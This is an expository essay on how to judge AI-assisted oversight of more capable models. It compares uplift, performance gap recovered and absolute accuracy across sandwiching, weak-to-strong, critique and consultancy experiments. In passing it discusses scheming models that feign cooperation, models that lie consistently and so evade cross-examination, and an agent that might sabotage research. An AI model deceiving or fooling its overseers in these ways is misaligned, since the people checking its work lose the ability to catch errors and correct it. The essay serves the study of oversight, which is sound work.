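# Relative and absolute standards for judging AI-assisted oversight

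## What is being compared when AI-assisted oversight is called adequate?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisors at the task. The usual methods of training and checking language models depend on people who can tell good output from bad. They rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. When raters can no longer tell whether a proof holds or a long program is safe to run, their ratings become much less useful, and training may favour answers that only look right.

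Programming shows how close people are to having to judge AI work that they cannot fully check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using AI to write 75% or more of their new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before the output passes expert understanding.

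The common proposal is to give that person AI help. An assistant model might look up evidence or point out flaws in the work, or two models might argue over whether it is right. The overseer is the person or weaker model that judges the work, and the overseen model is the more capable model that produced it. Sometimes the help comes from the overseen model itself, so the overseer cannot simply trust it. Experiments can measure whether such an arrangement works, but the answer depends on what the results are compared with. Assisted overseers may do better than they did alone and still fall well short of the best possible result, or of what the job requires.

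### Two ways to stage the problem

Researchers can grade an overseer only on questions whose answers they know. They hide these answers, called the ground truth, from the overseer.

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more about a task than one group of people, the non-experts, and less than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any technique that doesn't involve consulting the experts or anything they have written. The experts only assess the result at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind. It illustrates the design by asking whether people without clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical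 literature. Those people are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, except that in the experiment experts can still catch their mistakes.

A more recent restatement, in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), defines the effect of an oversight method as the gap between what the model achieves under non-expert and expert supervision. A smaller gap means a better method.

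Weak-to-strong training does without people. A small model takes the overseer's place, and a larger one learns from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Train the small model on ground truth and record how well it performs. Then have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Train the strong model on those labels and record how well it performs.
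3. Train another copy of the strong model on the ground truth, to find out how well it could have done with perfect supervision.

Ideally, the strong model already has most of the ability it needs, and flawed labels are enough to bring it out. But the model may instead learn to copy the flaws. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the weak model as a stand-in for humans and the strong one as a stand-in for the far more capable models that humans may have to oversee. This design is cheap and quick because no one has to recruit or pay human judges, but it doesn't show whether a small model's mistakes resemble those people would make.

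### The points on the scale

Both designs can produce an accuracy figure, but the figure means little on its own. If an overseer has to mark each of a model's answers as correct or incorrect, and half of them are correct, tossing a coin would give 50% accuracy. On a multiple-choice question with four options, chance is 25%. The overseer's accuracy without AI help, called the unassisted baseline, is usually above chance, and the same overseer's accuracy with help is usually higher still.

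An overseer who accepts every answer the overseen model gives will score the same as the model itself, so the model's own accuracy is called the deference baseline. The assisted overseer can score above or below this baseline. The ceiling, a best-case reference, is usually higher than both. In sandwiching, the ceiling is the experts' performance, and in weak-to-strong training it is the strong model's performance after training on ground truth.

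Someone has to choose the required level, because no experiment measures it. They have to consider how much harm a wrong judgment would do. On a hard enough task, the required level may be above the ceiling.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study from Google DeepMind by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, compares fact-checking by people, by a model, and by the two combined. Raters from an online pool marked 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers scored their answers against high-quality labels. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them 80.6%, and a fact-checking model that searched the web 87.7% by itself. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the model decided wherever it was confident and people judged the other 280 sentences. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the evidence the model had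 found.

How large an improvement is 91.3%? It is 16.2 points above an individual rater, 10.7 above the majority vote and 3.6 above the fact-checking model. All of these subtractions are correct, and a press release could use any of them. The largest would also flatter the human raters, who decided only about 15% of the cases behind the final figure. (The 87.7% is not a deference baseline in the strict sense, since the fact-checker is a separate model from the one that wrote the sentences. Deferring to the writer would mean marking every sentence accurate.)

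Changing the reference point can turn a gain into a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Few of these experiments concern oversight as such, and the second figure rests on only 171 results, which may differ from the rest. The other results, more than nine in ten, did not include a measurement of the AI working alone, so they could not be used for the second comparison.

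### Three standards

Researchers judge AI-assisted oversight by three main measures. The simplest is uplift, in percentage points:

**Uplift = assisted accuracy − unassisted baseline**

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is a fraction:

**PGR = (achieved performance − floor) / (ceiling − floor)**

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with perfect labels. PGR is negative if weak supervision leaves the strong model worse than the supervisor.

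The remaining standard is absolute accuracy, compared with a required level:

**Absolute accuracy = correct judgments / all judgments, which must be at least the level fixed in advance**

Uplift uses only the unassisted baseline, while PGR uses both a floor and a ceiling. Absolute accuracy uses neither and takes its reference point from outside the experiment.

The formulas also tend to measure different things. Uplift is usually based on how often a person with help picks the right answer, while PGR is usually based on how well the model trained by the overseer performs. An overseer who is right 70% of the time might train a model that is right 80% of the time, if the overseer's errors are scattered and the model does not learn them. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a capable model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

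*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes a related distinction between two understandings of scalable oversight. It can be a training method that should make honesty the model's best policy, or a check at the time of use, meant to catch false or harmful outputs. Accuracy of judgment bears directly on how well the check works. It is indirect evidence about a training method, because what matters in the end is how the trained model behaves.

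However, the PGR formula can be applied to judges as well as to trained models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a story they had not read, after seeing two models argue for opposing answers. Language-model judges were right 48% of the time when they saw only the question and the possible answers, 76% after a debate and 92.5% with the full text. With the first figure as the floor and the last as the ceiling, debate has a PGR of about 0.6. This PGR measures the judges' own accuracy, since no model was trained on their judgments, so readers need to check what kind of performance a PGR figure describes.

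### An invented example

Suppose researchers test AI assistance on two tasks. In both, the overseer marks answers as correct or incorrect, and half the answers are correct. We can compare uplift and PGR by using the unassisted score as the floor.

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted accuracy | 50% | 88% |
| Assisted accuracy | 70% | 92% |
| Ceiling | 75% | 99% |
| Uplift | 20 points | 4 points |
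| PGR | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Wrong judgments that remain | 30% | 8% |

The unassisted overseer is guessing on X and improves greatly with help, while on Y the overseer is already good and improves slightly. Uplift is five times as large on X as on Y, and PGR is more than twice as large. Other relative measures also favor X. The assisted overseer is 5 points short of the ceiling on X and 7 points short on Y, and help removes 40% of the original errors on X but only a third of them on Y.

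Yet out of a thousand judgments, the assisted overseer gets 300 wrong on X and 80 wrong on Y. If the job requires 90% accuracy, only Y passes. Better assistance would not bring X up to 90%, because its ceiling is 75%. Even a method with a perfect PGR of 1 would get a quarter of the judgments wrong.

Absolute accuracy is not the better measure for every purpose. Most of the 92% accuracy on Y was achieved without assistance, so that figure is little help in judging whether the assistance is worth having. The 20-point gain on X is good evidence that the assistance has some effect.

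### Comparing methods and relying on one

The right measure depends on how someone will use the answer. A researcher with several oversight methods wants to know which deserves more work. A developer or regulator may have just one method and must decide whether to act on its verdicts, for instance by running code it has approved.

For the researcher, the choice of standard matters less than the example suggests when the methods are compared on a single task. If two methods share the same unassisted baseline and the same ceiling, then uplift, PGR and absolute accuracy all rise with the assisted score, so they rank the methods in the same order. With a second task, the standards can give different rankings. One extra point of accuracy adds 0.04 to PGR on X, where the gap between baseline and ceiling is 25 points, and 0.09 on Y, where the gap is 11. A method that does well on Y can therefore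 have the higher average PGR while another method has the higher average uplift.

A high PGR may not be a sound basis for relying on a method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chat preferences and had reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which was clearly better. The team then tried another of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the research data, in Anthropic's production training with Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects that its simple way of drawing preferences out of the model was to blame, and it may be right. But a developer who had adopted the method because of its 0.78 would have gained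 almost nothing.

A decision to rely on oversight needs an error rate and some account of what the errors would do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to show that the agent's error rate in use stays below some bound, ε, and that errors at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome. The bound applies to the trained agent's mistakes, not those of the people who judged it. Neither claim depends on how those people would have done without help, or on how much of a performance gap the training closed. The tolerable ε depends on the setting, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues deliberately chose one in which a few mistakes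 can do only limited damage, because the agent works in an offline datacentre that the company resets after each run. They do not think anyone can yet make the argument convincingly.

Relative standards still matter in such decisions. If people are going to review a model's output anyway, a positive uplift is a good reason to give them the assistant, but a much weaker reason to approve the output. Each of the three standards therefore needs testing both as a way of ranking methods and as grounds for trusting one. So far, the experiments have mostly been used to rank methods. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using these oversight protocols in production.

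## Does outperforming unassisted people show that oversight works?

Uplift is the easiest of the three standards to measure, but its size depends heavily on how researchers set up the unassisted condition. Even a large uplift can leave overseers too inaccurate to rely on. The first sandwiching experiment, also one of the most encouraging, has both problems.

### People with an unreliable assistant

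The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited two groups of five people for Bowman and colleagues. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level and often require specialist knowledge. The other answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. Every question had four possible answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, and then a different 100 without it.

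People could use the assistant however they liked, and could reset it to wipe the conversation from its memory and ask again. They knew from the instructions that it would be wrong more than a quarter of the time if they just asked it for the answer, so they developed ways of checking it. People in the QuALITY group asked for a quotation containing the answer and then searched the story for it. People in the MMLU group asked about each possible answer separately, with a reset in between, to see whether its answers contradicted each other. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or longer chains of reasoning.

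In the results below, each vote combines the answers of four people and gives more weight to the confident ones.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote, no help | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
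| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Assistance raised individuals' accuracy by 18.2 points on MMLU and 28.2 on QuALITY. It raised the accuracy of the votes by 12.0 and 36.0 points, and the paper's introduction gives the largest of these four figures. The assisted individuals were about 10 points more accurate than the model at its best, so they can't have simply copied its answers. However, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the MMLU gain came from people answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

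Some of the uplift may be luck, because the two conditions used different questions. With only 100 questions in each, an easier set could raise the score by several points. However, everyone did the assisted questions first, so any benefit from practice raised the unassisted scores and made the uplift smaller. Gains of 18 and 28 points are very unlikely to be luck alone.

The researchers had told participants they wanted to know whether people could get 80 or 90% of the questions right, and on average neither group did. The QuALITY vote reached 86%, but the MMLU vote was 12 points below the estimate for a committee of experts.

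Overconfidence was a bigger problem. The vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those. On QuALITY, it was that confident on 89 questions and right on 88% of them. Anyone relying on these overseers would have had no warning of these errors. Bowman and colleagues found that people sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible, and concluded that the method was not ready for high-stakes use. They also pointed out that participants saw the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. People overseeing a model on questions that nobody can answer would not have that advantage.

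### How the researchers made the baseline

A sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who do badly alone. The QuALITY questions are meant for any college-educated adult fluent in English, so they are not hard for people who have read the story. Reading a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but Bowman and colleagues allowed only five minutes, and without help people got fewer than half the questions right.

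The 28-point uplift is therefore the value of the assistant to someone who has no time to read. People with plenty of time have a published score of 93.5%, which is 7.5 points above the assisted group's vote. On MMLU, the researchers restricted information instead of time by barring unassisted participants from searching the web or using any other outside source. A search engine might have supplied some of the 18-point uplift.

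These restrictions have a purpose. The model wasn't good enough to outperform capable people with time and resources, so the researchers had to handicap the people. But a shortage of time is different from a shortage of ability. A hurried reader who sees the right quotation can tell in seconds whether it supports an answer. Someone who can't follow a proof gets much less from seeing its most important line. The uplift on QuALITY may therefore say little about overseers who lack the ability to check. (Many debate experiments have a related weakness, because they hide the text from the judge.)

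Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five people in each group. Without help, these two scored far higher than the other four in their groups, with 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. The researchers left them out mainly because sandwiching assumes participants who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply, and these two didn't seem to lack any. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

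With all five people included, the average unassisted score would have been (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5, or 62.6%, on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. The uplift would also depend on how well the two excluded people did with the assistant, so the table gives the average uplift in percentage points under different assumptions.

| Score of the excluded person with help | MMLU uplift | QuALITY uplift |
|---|---|---|
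| Not counted, as published | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| 100% | 17.8 | 24.8 |
| The same as without help | 14.6 | 22.6 |
| The same as the others with help | 12.8 | 20.1 |

The exclusions inflated the result somewhat, but a large uplift would have remained even if the assistant had lowered both people's performance to the level of the rest.

However, the excluded MMLU participant, working alone, scored 84%, while the vote of four assisted people scored 78%. On QuALITY, the excluded participant scored 89% in the same five minutes, and the assisted vote scored 86%. The samples are small and the questions differed, but on both tasks the best overseer seems to have been a talented person with no AI. An organisation that needed accurate answers to these questions might have done better to hire people like those two than to give everyone else an assistant.

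The exclusions are still defensible as experimental design. The experiment is supposed to represent a future in which nobody can match the model, and keeping people who outperform it would defeat that purpose. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing such people makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

Unassisted people may also do badly because they are inexperienced, so an assistant that helps them at first can stop helping as they gain practice. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people judging the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident were right 69.3% of the time without help. Those who saw the model's search results and the evidence it had selected were right 73.3% of the time, a small but statistically significant gain. The study later used the same pool of raters again, after they had more practice. Unassisted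 accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and evidence no longer gave a significant gain on those 280 sentences, and raters who saw the model's full reasoning, judgments and confidence did significantly worse than those without help.

### Large gains from a low start

When people know very little about a task, a competent model can raise their score greatly even if they add almost nothing to its work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. Some of the questions came from TEM4, a Chinese test for university students of English, and were too hard for most of the graduates. Alone, they got 34.4% right. They then read pairs of answers, with full reasoning, from one of two versions of the Qwen model and chose an answer.

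| | Smaller Qwen model | Larger Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Model alone | 52.3% | 65.6% |
| People judging the model's answers | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Uplift | 25.0 points | 32.8 points |
| Margin over the model | 7.0 points | 1.6 points |

The uplift was greater with the larger model, but people improved on the model's own answers by only 1.6 points, or about one question in 64. The extra uplift came from the model's knowledge of English. As models improve, uplift can keep rising while people become less able to correct them, so a rise in uplift does not by itself show progress in oversight.

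The researchers were mainly interested in a more elaborate method, in which the model criticises its own answers, then criticises those critiques, and people judge the result. After two more rounds, people scored 71.9% on the larger model's work, 3.9 points above the model's own last round. This is better evidence that people were contributing something, although the score had dipped to 64.1% after the first extra round.

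### Help with finding flaws

Multiple-choice questions are a convenient test, but most of what models produce is prose or code. An assistant can help people evaluate these by writing critiques, which are comments that point out errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries, then asked human labellers to list as many flaws as they could in a summary of some aspect of a longer text. Labellers who saw eight of the model's comments, and could adopt any of them with a click, found about 50% more flaws than those without help.

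Longer lists of flaws could just mean that people were accepting bad suggestions. To check, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The writers also judged whether each complaint about their summaries was valid. They accepted 73% of the complaints from people working alone and 71% from people with help, so the quality of the complaints hardly changed.

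This is a real improvement, but assisted labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The share of complaints that were valid stayed nearly constant while valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The unassisted labellers were not trying to be as thorough as possible, because the instructions told everyone to read only as much of the text as they needed to write their critiques. Labellers who skipped a passage would be unlikely to notice that a summary had omitted something from it.

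Two years later, another OpenAI team tried the approach on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code. They tested it on programs written by ChatGPT, some with subtle bugs that paid contractors had inserted and others with ChatGPT's own errors that human raters had already caught. Experienced contractors then reviewed the code, some from scratch and some starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Other contractors rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

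Reviewers with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than reviewers without it, meaning that they were less likely to leave out a clear and serious problem. CriticGPT alone reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people alone did, and teams of people and CriticGPT fell in between. The teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, so people contributed mostly by removing bad comments. This filtering is useful, but uplift in comprehensiveness doesn't measure it or the false alarms that remain.

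McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would be best for training a model. To find out, they would have had to collect separate sets of ratings and train a model on each, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but noted that it might not, because critics could introduce consistent new errors into the ratings.

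The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of its critique, and in 24% of those cases decided that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rechecked flawless-rated answers without a critique, the figure was only 6%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Part of the fourfold gap may therefore come from how the answers were selected rather than from better judgment by the person. Without known correct ratings, it is also impossible to tell how many of the downgrades were justified.

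### More flaws, but better verdicts?

Someone who oversees a model usually has to decide whether to accept an answer, or which of two answers is better, as well as list errors. An assistant that makes people more suspicious will help them find flaws in bad work, but it may also lead them to reject good work. The main tests of CriticGPT could not measure how often people rejected good work, because every program in them had a known bug and a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time.

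Saunders and colleagues had started with a task much closer to giving a verdict, in which labellers compared answers. The researchers scored the labellers' choices against the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made the choices significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques produced only small improvements that were "within noise". Because detecting an effect on this task took far more labelling, the researchers switched to counting flaws, partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to see there.

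The model's critiques may still have helped with comparisons. A larger experiment might have found a gain, and the combined judgment of five people could have been wrong where the critiques were right. But language models are often trained on such comparisons, and the study's best-known result comes from a different task, on which improvement was easier to show.

Two studies from July 2026 measured how people respond to right and wrong AI output separately. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of its output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They could also revise their own ratings. They did so 21% of the time when the system was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right, so their revisions barely distinguished bad advice from good. (Leaving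 a rating alone can be the right response to bad advice, which is one reason to measure error detection and final ratings separately.)

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A default judgment is a court ruling in favour of one side because the other never responded, and someone has to check that the paperwork justifies it. With an AI assistant, reviewers were 5.3 points more accurate, and on most of the legal requirements they were also significantly faster, by 24% to 34%. Correct rejections rose by 33 points for one type of major error, and correct acceptances rose by 13 points for one type of minor error, so the assistant did not simply make reviewers stricter. The reviewers were checking legal filings rather than a model's work, so this is only indirect evidence about oversight of AI. But a 5.3-point gain in accuracy is arguably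 better evidence for an assistant than a 50% increase in reported flaws.

An overseer can reach a correct verdict through mistaken reasoning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most oversight experiments score only whether the judge was right to accept or reject a solution, and that researchers have given much less attention to whether a judge who rejects one has found what is wrong with it. Their collection of expert-checked solutions includes arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. An overseer who accepted such an argument would be scored as correct and would add to the uplift. The same overseer might do badly on harder problems, where a vague sense that something is wrong is less likely to be enough.

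### The case for measuring uplift anyway

Uplift is still a useful measure. If an assistant makes people who do badly at a task neither more accurate nor faster, there is little reason to give it to them. Bowman and colleagues used uplift in roughly this way. They wanted to show that on some tasks, careful people did poorly alone and improved substantially by talking to a model, because otherwise research on model-assisted oversight could hardly begin. They did not present the gain as proof that the oversight was adequate.

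Assisted people do not always outperform unassisted people, so it is informative when they do. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which programmers who started from an automated review found no more of the planted problems than programmers who reviewed the code entirely by hand. Jain and colleagues tried nine ways of presenting their fact-checker's output, and in the first round only one significantly improved accuracy on the hard sentences. Showing raters the model's reasoning and judgments gave them more information but little overall benefit. They did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

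Uplift also has a practical advantage over PGR because it doesn't require a ceiling, which may be impossible to measure on the hardest tasks.

However, oversight needs to improve accuracy only when unassisted people leave room for improvement. Saunders and colleagues noted that their summaries were not very difficult to evaluate, which limited how much any assistant could help. If unassisted people are already right 98% of the time, oversight can be fine even if an assistant adds nothing to their accuracy, and the assistant may still be worth having because it saves time.

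For these reasons, a fair test of uplift would compare assisted people with capable, practised people who have enough time and their normal tools, and would count wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. Passing it would be much more impressive than most of the gains above. Even if the assisted people passed, the assistant might have done better without them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a higher standard, that a well-designed assistant should enable the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone. The assisted participants in the 2022 experiment met that standard. CriticGPT's human partners met it only in part, because they raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT but were no better at covering the serious bugs.

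## Should assisted overseers have to beat simply trusting the model?

People who oversee a model that knows more than they do can raise their accuracy just by copying its answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers each. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to a language model, an uplift of 16 points. But the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so copying them all would have produced an uplift of 20 points.

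Uplift doesn't show whether overseers used good judgment or just copied the model. Someone who copied the model on a random 80% of these questions and answered the rest unaided would average 71%, but so could someone who examined every answer, fixed some of the model's mistakes and rejected some of its good answers. Copying can at best equal the deference baseline, which is 75% here. To beat it, overseers have to disagree with the model mostly when it is wrong.

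Deferring to the model also takes no time. The people in this experiment spent a median of about seven minutes on each question, and on average their final answers were worse than the model's initial ones. This is the best reason for asking overseers to beat simply trusting the model.

### Which answers people changed

The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, because the researchers wanted topics participants would know little about. Participants talked to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and could not look anything up. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested tactics that had seemed to work in the first sandwiching experiment, such as wiping its memory and asking again.

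Each person had three questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand and one that it had got wrong. People ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Judging from their overall score, they ended up with the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. They scored below the baseline because they introduced more errors than they removed.

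When the researchers read the conversations behind these 72 apparent catches, they found only 40 in which people had got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. That is about a fifth of the errors they could have caught. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer by itself. In the remaining 12, the person had learned nothing useful, made a slip with the controls, already known the answer or broken the rules. A model with consistent false beliefs, or one that lied competently, would give people fewer contradictions to find.

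Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, they were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the rest. This result came from an exploratory analysis in which each person had only one question the model had got wrong, so it needs to be replicated. It is still the most useful result of the experiment, and it would not have shown up in a comparison of overall accuracy.

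### Knowing some of the answers already

The participants in the first sandwiching experiment comfortably beat their model. But Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on the MMLU exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent no messages and worse when they had reset the conversation at least once. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in the reading-comprehension questions.

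If the gain had come from cross-examining the model, we might expect the opposite. The pattern fits better with the simpler strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspect, in which overseers answer what they know and trust the model on the rest.

Some rough arithmetic supports them. Individuals in that experiment scored 57.2% alone on four-option questions, which is what they would get by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. People who answered the 43% themselves and copied the model on everything else would score about 76%, provided the model did as well on those questions as it did overall. The assisted participants scored 75.4%.

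This doesn't prove that people worked that way. They probably talked longer about questions they found hard, which would produce the same pattern even if talking helped. The model may also have been weaker on the questions that people couldn't answer. But a team can evidently beat the deference baseline by a wide margin without finding any flaws in the model's reasoning. The advantage comes from facts that people know and the model doesn't, and there will be fewer of those as models improve.

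### Trusting a model that has learned to persuade

In open consultancy, the model chooses an answer and argues for it. Fabien Roger, who proposed the method in *Open consultancy* (2024), had a particular kind of training in mind:

1. Ask the model to choose one of two answers and justify its choice.
2. Show the answer and the justification to a non-expert, who estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
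3. Use that estimate as the model's reward, so that the model learns to be as convincing as possible.

The non-expert is needed only for training. After that, people defer to whichever answer the model selects.

Roger argues that deferring to a model that might be scheming (pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate) need not be reckless, because the reward constrains it. Let *c* be how convincing the model can make the correct answer and *w* how convincing it can make the wrong one. A model that maximizes its reward and can tell which case is stronger will choose the correct answer whenever *c* is greater than *w*, even if it would otherwise mislead people. Suppose the truth is easier to argue for on 85 questions out of 100. A model trained on this reward will choose correctly on those 85, while a scheming model without that training could choose wrongly on all 100.

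In random consultancy, where someone assigns the model its answer, the non-expert also needs *c* to be greater than *w* to do better than chance. Roger therefore considers open consultancy about as safe against scheming as random consultancy, and usually more accurate. He thinks it can also sometimes beat debate. If a question needs a long calculation, a debater has little reason to start one that may contradict its assigned side, while an open consultant can finish the calculation before choosing an answer. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat debate on the QuALITY reading questions if researchers trained the model in this way.

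The argument depends on the truth being easier to defend, and a commenter on the post saw no reason to assume this. An expert could give a non-expert a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. The non-expert might find both convincing, so the reward would not favour either. In a debate, the non-expert has to choose between them, and each side can attack the other's proof. The commenter thought open consultancy was a better baseline when people lack the time to check the work than when they lack the expertise.

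Even so, Roger's proposal is a natural comparison for new oversight methods because it is close to what developers already do. Ordinary training on human ratings also rewards answers that people find convincing. A more elaborate method that can't beat Roger's proposal has not improved on current practice.

Most experiments use a baseline that is easier to beat than Roger's. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the model choose its answer but did not train it to persuade, and a judge then decided whether to believe it. Losing to this kind of baseline is stronger evidence against a method than losing to Roger's, and beating it is weaker evidence for the method.

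### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues also left out the training in their second, larger study, but gave their overseers much better working conditions. They paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions from the same kinds of fields, with about 20 minutes of web research on each. Everyone first read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

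| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its research list, then research | 73% |
| Research with no AI (10 people) | 73% |

The list did not help participants, and in the first of two waves, those who had it did significantly worse. No group reached the 75% that someone could have scored without doing any research. At 20 minutes a question, the 106 freelancers would have spent about 1,700 hours on that research.

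The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had followed all of the suggestions, found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. The suggestions partly caused this. Experts judged that, for questions GPT-4 had got wrong, only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

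The scores of the ten people without AI varied far more than those of the other groups. Two of them got 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got only 50% and 58%. The other groups' scores clustered near GPT-4's own accuracy, as they would if most people usually accepted its answers. Seeing the model's answer may have helped the weakest participants and held back the best, but ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they were not in the randomised part of the study.

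Recchia and colleagues say their results cover two simple methods and imply little about stronger ones, such as debates with several rounds. However, they knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

### The same pattern outside oversight

Experiments on other kinds of work with AI have often had similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. As in their later *AutoAnalysis*, people with AI did better on average than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

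One research team had tested the same design on several tasks, and two of its results show the difference:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The figures for hotel reviews are very close to the 55%, 75% and 71% in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suspect that people who are better at a task are better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, the outlook for scalable oversight is poor, because it is meant for tasks that the model does better than people.

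In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference.

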